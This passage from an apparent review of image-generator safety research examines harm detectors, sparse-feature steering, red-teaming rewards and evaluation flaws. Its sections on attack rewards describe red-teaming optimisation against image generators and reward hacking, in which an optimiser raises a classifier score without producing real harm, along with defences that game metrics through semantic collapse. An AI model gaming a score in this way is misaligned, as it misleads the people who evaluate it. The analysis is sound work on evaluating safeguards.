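Wukong's examples suited the task better than IGD's. The researchers made 76,400 pictures, using ten random starting points for each of 7,640 prompts, and a judge model labelled each picture. The same prompt often produced both safe and unsafe pictures, so a detector that used only the prompt could not label them all correctly. Wukong distinguished harmful pictures from harmless ones with 94.5 percent accuracy on its own test set, 92.3 percent on the CoPro set and 85.8 percent on I2P, where calling every picture safe would be right at least 68 percent of the time.

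Wukong was between 83 and 94 percent accurate at naming the kind of harm. This measure is lenient because the top guess counts as correct if it matches any of the picture's labels. For a bloody assault labelled as both violent and shocking, either answer would be correct. The researchers give no figures for individual categories, so good results on sexual content and violence could hide poor ones on self-harm. They found that category labels helped. A version trained only on "safe" and "unsafe" labels had an AUC of 0.893 on Wukong's own test set, compared with 0.955 for the full version, though the two versions also had different final layers.

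The signal appears very early. At the first denoising step, when the grid looks like pure noise to a person, Wukong's AUC was already above 0.7 on all three sets, and it peaked within the first ten steps. In one example, the researchers gave Stable Diffusion a prompt for a bloody scene, then switched to a prompt for a dog on grass from the second step onwards, and the finished picture still contained blood.

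That single example doesn't show that the first step settles everything. The medium setting of Safe Latent Diffusion starts its corrections several steps in, yet *Concept Steerers* (Kim and Ghadiyaram, 2025) reports that it cut the share of nude pictures for I2P prompts from 17.8 to 3.95 percent. So even when nudity is likely from the start, it may still be avoidable several steps later.

### A rough picture at step 20

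FlowGuard runs its check later, on a picture that a person could recognise. Running the generator's full decoder at every step would be slow, so Yang and colleagues replaced it with a linear map, which computes each pixel as a weighted sum of numbers in the grid. This produces a blurry picture 128 pixels wide. A filter then removes the finest detail, and an ordinary image classifier classifies the filtered picture.

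The filter improved accuracy, probably mainly by removing noise. The result also means that coarse shapes and colours are enough to recognise many harmful pictures at this stage. Later steps still add information, as F1 rose from about 0.75 at the earliest steps tested to 0.95 at the end.

For a new generator, the researchers trained only a new linear map and kept the classifier. The classifier was 89 percent accurate on Z-Image but missed about a third of the harmful pictures from SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5. This partial transfer is weak evidence about whether generators share an internal category of harm, because the classifier works on pictures, and a blurry nude looks much the same whichever model generated it.

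FlowGuard doesn't identify the kind of harm it detects. The vision-language model that labelled its training pictures was instructed to sort each unsafe picture into one of seven categories, which included humiliation and privacy violation but not self-harm. However, the detector was trained only on the safe-or-unsafe label, and the results aren't broken down by category.

### Finding a feature and changing it

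A detector can pick up a signal that the generator doesn't use. To find out whether a signal affects the picture, researchers have to change the signal. One way to do this is with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that splits a model's activations (the numbers inside it as it runs) into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope that each feature represents a single recognisable thing, such as nudity or snow.

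Kim and Ghadiyaram trained one on the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4. For an activation x with 768 numbers, it calculates the strengths z of 3,072 features, keeps the 32 strongest and sets the rest to zero:

$$z = \text{Top-}32\big(\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}})\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Training adjusts the weights W and constants b to make the reconstruction x̂ as close to x as possible. Each column of W_dec is then the direction for one feature, and no one specifies in advance what the features should be.

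To find the features for a concept, the researchers feed in a short list of words and see which features become active. They then add those features' directions to the user's prompt, multiplied by a strength λ:

$$x' = x + \lambda\, W_{\text{dec}}\, z_{\text{concept}}$$

A negative λ removes the concept. Suppose the nudity words activate one feature at strength 3 and another at strength 1. With λ = −0.5, the method subtracts 1.5 units of the first direction and 0.5 of the second. It subtracts the same amounts whether the prompt requests a nude or a vegetable garden. The method therefore, in effect, uses a fixed direction for the concept, like those built from word lists or matched pairs, except that the autoencoder has first split it into parts and discarded the weak ones.

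The method worked very well for nudity. The share of I2P pictures in which NudeNet found nudity fell from 17.8 to 0.36 percent. The autoencoder had learned its features from the I2P prompts, but the rate also fell, from 87 to 4 percent on average, on four sets of adversarial prompts outside its training data. The tenth of the encoder's twelve layers gave the best result. Pictures made from ordinary captions scored only slightly worse on the standard quality measures, although those measures can miss real damage.

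These concepts don't have the same boundaries as policy categories. The nudity list has nine words and phrases for bare bodies and body parts, so it is narrower than "sexual content". The violence list is just "violence, blood", which leaves out much of what would count as violent under a policy, such as threats with a weapon, but includes the blood on a first-aid slide. The main experiments include neither hate nor self-harm.

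### Features in diffusion transformers

Newer generators, including FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5, use a transformer as the denoising network, and text and picture mix throughout much of it. In *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared places to intervene: the text encoder, then the blocks that combine the words with the forming picture, then the blocks closer to the final texture and layout. They argue that the middle blocks often give the best results, because harmful ideas begin to attach to parts of the picture there, while changes in the last blocks are powerful but fragile.

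The SafeDIG method runs a safe prompt and its harmful counterpart through the generator, subtracts one activation from the other, and trains an autoencoder to learn sparse features of the difference. To change a picture, it either blends an activation with a safer reconstruction or pushes it away from the harmful features. For example, a 30 percent blend of an activation value of 2.0 with a safe reconstruction of 1.0 gives 1.7.

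Xue and colleagues learned the features from six I2P categories. For the seventh, sexual content, they kept these features and used a few examples to adjust only the decoder, the part that turns features back into activations. The table gives the percentage of pictures flagged before and after steering.

| Category of the prompt | FLUX.1 before | After | Stable Diffusion 3.5 before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
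| Self-harm | 29.0 | 13.5 | 48.4 | 28.2 |
| Hate | 25.8 | 17.5 | 57.4 | 33.9 |
| Illegal activity | 22.6 | 10.0 | 43.4 | 22.7 |
| Shocking | 35.7 | 14.5 | 58.0 | 33.9 |
| Violence | 23.7 | 9.6 | 49.3 | 27.2 |
| Harassment | 21.2 | 11.5 | 46.3 | 25.5 |
| Sexual (adapted) | 16.5 | 8.0 | 29.6 | 16.2 |

The rate for sexual prompts fell by 52 percent on FLUX.1 and 45 percent on Stable Diffusion 3.5, about as much as the overall rate. Features learned from other harms evidently helped reduce this one, so they seem broader than a single policy category. They might still represent something other than harm, such as gloom or bare skin. The comparison also lacks a random-feature control comparable to the random direction in Poppi and colleagues' tests.

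Using sparse features does not guarantee success either. In the same comparison, SAeUron, an earlier sparse-autoencoder method that intervenes at a fixed place, lowered the overall rate on FLUX.1 only from 24.7 to 21.0 percent, while SafeDIG lowered it to 11.5 percent.

The table has rows for hate and self-harm, but it doesn't fill the gap left by *Concept Steerers*, because the rows describe the prompts and the scores come from Q16 and NudeNet, which can't identify either harm. The smaller drop for hate on FLUX.1, 32 percent, doesn't prove that hate lacks a usable feature, since on Stable Diffusion 3.5 the score for hate fell by 41 percent, much like the other categories. Researchers have steered pictures made from hate and self-harm prompts, but these scores can't show whether a feature controls hateful or self-harm imagery.

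### Do concepts form early and details late?

Diffusion models generally settle the broad composition first and the fine detail later. Harms that depend on what a scene is about might therefore form earlier than harms that depend on how its parts look. *STARE* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a red-teaming study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, reports this pattern. Its conceptual harms, which form earlier, include threats and attacks on people's identity. Its detailed harms are insults and obscenity.

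These labels are based on text that a second model, LLaVA, wrote when given each picture and the beginning of a sentence to continue. Detoxify then scored that text for toxicity, severe toxicity, obscenity, threats, insults and identity attacks. A picture therefore counts as an "identity attack" if LLaVA wrote one after seeing it, whatever the picture shows.

The researchers optimised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to raise an attack reward based on these scores, and then looked for the steps that mattered. They first made small random changes at each step and measured the effect on the score R:

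$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_z\left[\frac{R(+\eta z) - R(-\eta z)}{2\eta}\right]$$

Here z is a random change and η is its size. As printed, the formula gives zero at every step, because a random change and its opposite are equally likely, so the two terms have the same average and cancel. The non-zero values in the paper's maps must come either from sampling error or from a slightly different calculation, such as one that uses the size of each difference. The maps are therefore weak evidence about timing.

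In a second, more convincing experiment, Mao and colleagues set the network's updates to zero during part of the process, so the grid passed through those steps unchanged. The early window covers the first 15 of the 40 steps, and the late window covers the last 20. The table gives the percentage of continuations with each label, along with results for no picture and for pictures from the unmodified generator.

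| Condition | Identity attack | Threat | Insult | Obscenity | Any label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No picture | 0.60 | 0.80 | 2.80 | 5.10 | 5.20 |
| Untouched generator | 3.97 | 0.22 | 6.11 | 10.63 | 11.15 |
| Optimised generator | 6.14 | 4.38 | 15.95 | 29.73 | 31.36 |
| Without early updates | 2.31 | 1.83 | 15.62 | 22.16 | 23.84 |
| Without late updates | 5.88 | 4.21 | 10.34 | 19.84 | 25.17 |
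| Without either | 2.08 | 1.64 | 9.87 | 17.44 | 18.93 |

Removing the early updates cut scores for identity attacks by 62 percent and threats by 58 percent, but insults by only 2 percent. Removing the late ones cut insults by 35 percent and obscenity by 33 percent, but identity attacks and threats by 4 percent each. General damage to the pictures would probably lower all the scores together, so this pattern is evidence that different steps affect different labels in the optimised model.

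Obscenity fits the theory badly, though. Removing the early updates cut it by 25 percent, nearly as much as removing the late ones, even though the early window is shorter. Per step removed, obscenity fell by about the same amount in both windows, 0.50 percentage points in the early one and 0.49 in the late one. Of the four labels, only insults clearly depend on the late steps.

The low starting rates also make the percentage drops look more dramatic than the counts. Identity attacks fell from about 61 to 23 in every 1,000 continuations, and threats from 44 to 18. Both drops are well outside the reported error, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. But the same early steps accounted for about 76 obscene continuations in every 1,000, more than the drops in identity attacks and threats combined. A safeguard that looked for "conceptual" harm only in the early steps would be monitoring steps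 that contribute at least as much to obscenity.

In the last row of the table, both windows are removed, so only 5 of the 40 updates remain and the picture should be little more than noise. Yet LLaVA's output still included at least one of the labels 19 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for finished pictures from the unmodified generator. Something other than the picture, such as the text given to LLaVA alongside it, probably contributes a good deal to these scores.

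The evidence for ordinary generators is even thinner. Mao and colleagues found only a weak and diffuse pattern in the untouched model. Identity attacks were slightly more sensitive to steps 12 to 22, most of which lie outside the window they call early, and obscenity to steps 29 to 39. They did not repeat the removal experiment on that model. Optimising the same generator in a different way also left the pattern diffuse, so the sharp timing pattern seems to come from their particular method. They studied the timing in only one generator and say that other designs need testing.

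The split between concept and detail doesn't map neatly onto policy categories, because each category probably contains harms of both kinds. A crowd at a rally takes shape early, but a small swastika on one armband can make the picture hateful. A threat may depend on the whole scene or on whether an object in someone's hand turns out to be a knife or a phone.

A more direct test would use an unmodified generator and label its finished pictures by category, as Liu and colleagues did. Researchers could then train a detector at every step to see when each category becomes recognisable. They could also remove updates at different steps to see which categories disappear from the pictures. Mao and colleagues leave self-harm imagery and identity-based hate to future work. They expect the clearest timing in harms that have distinct conceptual and detailed parts, and self-harm would be a hard case.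 The early steps might produce a person with an injured arm, and the picture could then show self-harm or first aid depending on whether a few pixels become a blade or a bandage in the late steps.

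## Do toxicity scores used as attack rewards measure what matters?

An attack reward usually combines a harm score with terms for relevance and variety. For a prompt p and the picture x it produces, the general form is

$$R(p, x) = h(x) + \alpha\, m(p, x) + \beta\, v(p)$$

Here h is the harm score, m measures how well the picture fits the subject the testers care about, and v measures how much the prompt differs from earlier ones. The weights α and β set how much m and v count. Mao and colleagues based h on the toxicity of text that a second model wrote about the picture, but researchers more often take it from an image classifier.

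The extra term m keeps a red-teaming method from getting high scores with pictures unrelated to the harm under test, and v keeps it from repeating a single success, a failure usually called mode collapse. *From Seed to Harvest* (Quaye, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) points out that methods that learn by trial and error from a reward often fail in this second way.

Neither term checks whether the picture is harmful. Suppose α is 0.5 and β is 0.2, and two pictures have a relevance of 0.7 and a variety of 0.5, which adds 0.45 to each reward. A picture of real self-harm with a harm score of 0.80 gets a reward of 1.25. A first-aid slide with a harm score of 0.90 gets 1.35, so training moves towards prompts that produce first-aid slides.

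Optimisation makes such mistakes more common because it keeps whatever scores highest. In a hypothetical run of 10,000 pictures, 100 are harmful. The classifier scores 30 of the harmful pictures above 0.95, but it also wrongly scores 1 percent of the harmless ones (99 pictures) that high. The method learns from these 129 top-scoring pictures, most of which are harmless, and the next round will contain more pictures like them. Raising a reward without achieving what it was meant to measure is called reward hacking.

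GenBreak, a red-teaming method from 2025, averages the scores of several image classifiers, partly to prevent reward hacking. Averaging helps when the classifiers make different mistakes. For example, an image that scores 0.95 on one classifier and 0.20 on two others averages 0.45. Averaging helps less if all three are built on CLIP, and it can't detect a harm that none of them covers.

### The choice of classifier can change the winner

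Quaye and colleagues compared four sets of prompts for testing image generators. People wrote the first set of 1,000, divided equally among bias, hate, sexual content and violence. Language models wrote the other three sets, one from the human prompts, one from general descriptions of strategy, and one from both. The last set, made with a method the researchers call Seed2Harvest, has 27,650 prompts. The table shows the percentage of pictures that each classifier flagged.

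| Source of the prompts | NudeNet | Stable Diffusion filter | Q16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.1 | 15.4 | **18.4** |
| Models, from human prompts | 40.0 | 3.0 | 16.7 |
| Models, from strategies | **51.4** | 1.5 | 12.5 |
| Models, from both | 30.8 | **36.3** | 11.7 |

A different set of prompts ranked first on each classifier. On NudeNet, the prompts written from strategies alone ranked first and the Seed2Harvest prompts ranked last. The two sets swapped places on the Stable Diffusion filter, although both classifiers are meant to detect nudity or sexual content. The Seed2Harvest prompts also ranked last on Q16, though the paper's text puts the strategy prompts last.

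Whether Seed2Harvest or the human prompts have the higher average depends on which classifiers are included. Averaging all three puts Seed2Harvest slightly ahead, at 26.3 percent against 25.0. Averaging only the other two, without the Stable Diffusion filter, puts the human prompts ahead, at 29.8 percent against 21.3.

Strangely, the Stable Diffusion filter flagged 40.7 percent of the pictures from Seed2Harvest prompts about bias, slightly more than the 39.6 percent it flagged from sexual prompts. NudeNet flagged 31.2 percent of the pictures from hate prompts and 35.6 percent of those from sexual prompts. Perhaps the generators added nudity that nobody had requested, the new prompts drifted away from their categories, or many of the flags were false alarms. Quaye and colleagues relied on the classifiers for these results, so we can't tell from the figures which explanation is right. A method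 that used the filter's score as its reward would still treat prompts about bias as very effective.

The comparison with the human prompts is also uneven. People had submitted the pictures for that set to a public challenge for finding unsafe output, so they had presumably picked them as failures. For the Seed2Harvest prompts, the researchers scored one picture from each of five generators.

Variety is also hard to measure. The Seed2Harvest prompts mention 535 places, compared with 58 in the human set, which the paper presents as a large gain in diversity. But there are about 28 times as many prompts, so some of the increase comes from the size of the set. A prompt that names a new place also doesn't necessarily reveal a new kind of failure.

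### Safe pictures with nobody in them

Defences have the same problem in reverse, because their developers want the harm score to fall. In *ASCG*, Kil, Park and colleagues (2026) tested ways of removing nudity from the output of Stable Diffusion 1.4. Their judge model labelled each picture fully explicit, partly exposed, safe or "not relevant", which for nudity means no human figure. The table gives the percentages for the 79 Ring-A-Bell prompts.

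| Method | NudeNet flags | Fully explicit | Partly exposed | Safe | No person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 68.4 | 74.7 | 10.1 | 11.4 | 3.8 |
| RECE | 11.4 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 51.9 | 45.6 |
| SAFREE | 8.9 | 12.7 | 19.0 | 58.2 | 10.1 |
| ASCG | 69.6 | 8.9 | 44.3 | 39.2 | 7.6 |

RECE, an earlier method that edits the generator's weights, produced no fully explicit pictures, but 36 of its 79 pictures had no person in them, a clear case of semantic collapse. Counting only explicit nudity would give RECE a perfect score despite this. The problem depended on the prompts, since on another test set, UnlearnDiff, only 8.5 percent of RECE's pictures lacked a person.

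The team's own method, also called ASCG, shows the opposite pattern. NudeNet flagged its pictures about as often as those from the unprotected generator, but the share the judge labeled fully explicit fell from 74.7 to 8.9 percent. Much of the disagreement probably comes from pictures labeled partly exposed, which range from swimsuits to toplessness. Kil and colleagues count these as successes, which puts ASCG ahead of SAFREE by 83.5 to 77.2 percent. Counting only the safe pictures would put SAFREE ahead by 58.2 to 39.2 percent. Companies could therefore reasonably prefer different methods depending on whether they allow toplessness.

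Most of the same team also wrote a companion study on spatial guidance, which steers separate regions of a picture. Kil and colleagues used NudeNet and Q16 to rescore pictures that their judge had already labelled. The ranking of methods changed, most of all for self-harm. By Q16, the strongest setting of Safe Latent Diffusion was the best method tested, with 13.3 percent of its pictures flagged, while the team's new method, EBSG, had 55.0 percent flagged. By the judge's success rate, Safe Latent Diffusion was the worst, at 5.0 percent, and EBSG was among the best, at 58.3 percent.

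The judge also introduces bias. For self-harm, it is instructed to label a picture "not relevant" if it shows no people and no sign of self-harm, and the success rate counts that label as a failure. If a safeguard turned a self-harm request into a pleasant landscape, the result would count as a failure, whereas a calm hospital scene would pass. Although the label is meant for ruined pictures, it also penalises some harmless ones. The researchers acknowledge that the label can include coherent pictures and that their success rate doesn't directly measure how well a picture fits its prompt.

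Yousaf and colleagues use "semantic collapse" for a related change inside the text encoder. Safety training can move the embeddings of ordinary prompts closer together and change which prompts are nearest to each other. The researchers measure the embeddings' spread, meaning the average squared distance from their mean, before and after training. With the safeguard DES, food prompts kept 68 percent of their original spread and lost the most accuracy on TIFA's detailed questions. Across categories, a smaller spread went with a larger loss of accuracy (correlation −0.86).

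That collapse is at least partly avoidable. When Yousaf and colleagues added terms to the training objective that penalise squeezing and preserve neighbours, the generator scored 75.4 on TIFA, close to the original 76.3, and the average attack success rate was 1.2 percent, down from 67.6. These terms block a shortcut to a better main score for a defence, roughly as the relevance term does for an attack.

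### Guiding and grading with the same classifier

Some safeguards use a classifier while a picture is being generated. At each step they estimate the finished picture, work out which small changes would lower its harm score, and adjust the generator's prediction accordingly. If researchers then grade the finished pictures with the same classifier, the test is circular. Suppose a generator makes 100 nude pictures and the classifier detects 80. A safeguard that fixed only those 80 would get a perfect grade from the same classifier, although 20 nudes remained. A second classifier that also detects 80 percent, but makes unrelated mistakes, would flag about 16 of the 20.

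Choi and Yoon (2026) avoid this in *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing*. They guide the generator with a nudity detector built on CLIP and grade the results with a different detector, NudeNet. On a fast four-step generator, the attack success rate for the Ring-A-Bell prompts fell from 70.9 to 15.2 percent. They then tried NudeNet as the guide, with LLaVA and GPT-4o as judges, and found similar safety with either guide. They could make this comparison only because the judges were separate from both guides.

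Separate classifiers don't protect against collapse. Choi and Yoon tested an earlier method, DVE, at two strengths on the generator FLUX. The stronger setting lowered the attack success rate from 41.8 to 29.1 percent. It also lowered a score that predicts how well people would think the pictures fit their prompts, from 0.261 to 0.220, which is close to the 0.218 for the same prompts paired with unrelated photographs.

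Other researchers go further and train on the harm score. In *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, Han and Lee (2026) leave the generator unchanged and train a small network to decide how strongly to steer it at each stage. At the end of each picture, the network receives the reward

$$r = \lambda_a A(x) - \lambda_u U(x) + \lambda_v S(x, p)$$

where A rates how attractive the picture is, U is a harm score that mixes NudeNet with OpenAI's moderation service, and S measures how well the picture fits the prompt. This is much like an attack reward with the sign of the harm score reversed. Without this final reward, the network still received rewards for lowering the harm score along the way. The share of inappropriate pictures rose only from 19 to 22 percent on ordinary I2P prompts, but picture quality and the match with the prompt both got noticeably worse.

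Han and Lee measure their main results with the same kind of mixed score they used in training. To rule out circularity, they also graded the pictures with Q16, which they had kept out of training. Their significance test is less reassuring because it uses scores from a third network they trained to imitate NudeNet and the moderation service.

In *SafeDiffusion-R1*, Kumar, Deria and colleagues (2026) train the generator itself. Their reward is the similarity between the picture and the prompt, as measured by a CLIP-based model. If the prompt is unsafe, they first move its embedding in a "safe" direction, so the reward is highest for a harmless version of the request. On nudity prompts, this cut NudeNet's average unsafe score from 0.99 to 0.002. A simpler reward, which only penalised similarity to unsafe prompts, reached 0.018. These scores are nearly tied, but the simpler reward raised FID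 (higher is worse) from 90.9 to 167.5, while the full one raised it to 98.5. The simpler version was also trained on fewer prompts and no harmless ones, so the reward may not explain the whole difference.

NudeNet and Q16 again rank two versions of a generator differently. Kumar and colleagues defined the reward for one version with both safe and unsafe reference phrases, and for the other with unsafe phrases only. On the I2P prompts, the unsafe-only version had fewer NudeNet detections (15, against 31), but Q16 flagged 33.4 percent of its pictures as inappropriate, against 18.1 percent for the other version. A team that looked only at NudeNet would have chosen the version with nearly twice as many pictures flagged by Q16.

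### Omissions, false alarms and exploited errors

A harm score can differ from the harm people care about in three ways, and each needs a different remedy.

Toxicity scores can omit harms entirely. NudeNet has no label for violence, and no classifier can tell from the pixels whether a real person consented to a picture. Some scores even count a harm as safe. Choi and Yoon trained a violence detector on I2P, using the violence, self-harm and shocking categories as unsafe examples and the rest, including hate and sexual content, as safe ones. That is workable for a narrow detector, and the researchers claim nothing about hate symbols or self-harm. But if the detector were used as a general attack reward, it would steer testing away from hateful pictures. Collecting more labels for violence would not help, because the missing harm needs its own score or a different kind of check.

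**Harmless depictions.** In Kumar and colleagues' test, NudeNet made 646 detections in the unprotected generator's images, but 342 of them were feet, bellies and armpits. Excluding those body parts lowers the counts for the two trained versions from 15 and 31 to 3 and 4, so nearly all of the difference between them came from body parts that few policies forbid showing. Researchers can fix this by not counting those labels, but that wouldn't help with the first-aid slide.

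The errors that optimisation finds may be so rare in ordinary pictures that a normal test misses them. Han and Lee measured how often the network that imitates their two classifiers missed pictures those classifiers would call harmful. It missed 4 percent when nothing was working against it, 6 percent with their own safeguard active, and 17 percent when they optimised attacks against the whole system. Only the pictures it received had changed. Because these errors appear only after an optimiser has found them, researchers can't list them in advance and have to look at the optimised pictures.

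### What scores are good for

The first argument for automatic harm scores is that they save time. Seed2Harvest led to more than 138,000 new pictures. At ten seconds each, one person would need about 48 eight-hour days to look at them all once, and a careful study would have several people look at each one. Kil and colleagues collected 1,662 human votes for their companion study, enough to check a few hundred pictures. Without automatic scores, most red-teaming on this scale would not happen. Even a mediocre score can help reviewers decide which pictures to look at first.

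Scores are also repeatable, because the same version of a classifier normally gives the same picture the same score. Another team can therefore check the result or try a different threshold. The classifier's error rates also stay the same on a fixed set of pictures that nobody has optimised against it. This makes scores useful for comparing two classifiers, or for regrading old pictures as Kil and colleagues did.

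Comparisons are less reliable when each team generates its own pictures. *ASCG* and the companion study both tested unprotected Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the 79 Ring-A-Bell prompts with a judge from the same family. One reports that 74.7 percent of the pictures were fully explicit and the other 50.6 percent, a 24-point gap that could be mistaken for the effect of a safeguard. NudeNet's rates for that generator also differ, though they match exactly for some other methods, so at least some of the pictures were probably different.

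These problems usually don't change the conclusion when an effect is large. Kumar and colleagues' detections still fell from 304 to 3 or 4 with feet, bellies and armpits left out, and any plausible choice of labels would show a reduction in nudity. The scores are much less useful for deciding whether 3 detections is better than 4.

### Correcting the flagged rate

If people label some of the pictures, researchers can use precision and recall to correct the share that a classifier flagged. Pictures that are both flagged and harmful make up a share of the total equal to the flagged rate times precision. They also make up a share equal to the true rate times recall. Setting the two equal gives

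$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{flagged rate} \times \text{precision}}{\text{recall}}$$

In the companion study, people and the judge both labelled 328 pictures from an unprotected generator and two safeguarded ones, covering eight kinds of harm. The judge labelled 85 of them, or 25.9 percent, as full violations. People agreed on 32 of those 85, for a precision of 37.6 percent, and found 34 full violations in all, for a recall of 94.1 percent. The corrected rate is 0.259 × 0.376 / 0.941, or 10.4 percent, so the judge's uncorrected rate was about two and a half times the corrected rate.

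The formula is exact for the pictures that people have labelled. For other pictures, it relies on precision and recall staying the same, and the result can be badly wrong if they don't. For example, applying the same correction to the 74.7 percent in *ASCG* would suggest that only 30 percent of the unprotected generator's pictures were fully explicit. That is almost certainly too low, because those prompts were all meant to produce nudity and the judge agreed with people much more often about sexual pictures than about harassment (93 percent against 70, with the safe and partial labels merged).

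Optimisation breaks the assumption in a predictable direction. The first row of the next table shows the hypothetical classifier from the first section, which flagged 125 of 1,000 pictures with 64 percent precision and 80 percent recall. The other two rows, also invented, show what could happen after training an attack to raise the score and after training a defence to lower it.

| 1,000 pictures | Flagged | Actual precision | Actual recall | Rate using the old precision and recall | True rate |
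|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before optimisation | 125 | 64% | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| After the attack trains | 500 | 20% | 80% | 40% | 12.5% |
| After the defence trains | 20 | 75% | 15% | 1.6% | 10% |

Most of the pictures flagged under the attack are false alarms. Only 100 of the 500 are harmful, and the classifier misses another 25 that are. Judged by the number of flagged pictures, harm seems four times as common as before the attack, but the true rate has risen by only a quarter. Under the defence, the classifier flags 20 pictures, 15 of them harmful, and misses 85 of the 100 harmful pictures. The drop in flagged pictures suggests that the defence removed 84 percent of the harm, but the true rate is the same as it was without the attack or the defence.

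So people have to label a sample of the optimised pictures. Measuring precision is fairly easy, because reviewers only need to look at flagged pictures. Measuring recall takes more work, because the missed pictures are scattered among the unflagged ones. In the defence example, reviewers could check all 20 flagged pictures and a random 200 of the other 980. They would expect to find about 17 harmful pictures in that sample, but chance could easily make it 10 or 25, which would put the true rate between about 6 and 14 percent. That range is wide, but it rules out 1.6 percent. If the team then trains the defence further against the same score, it will need a fresh sample.
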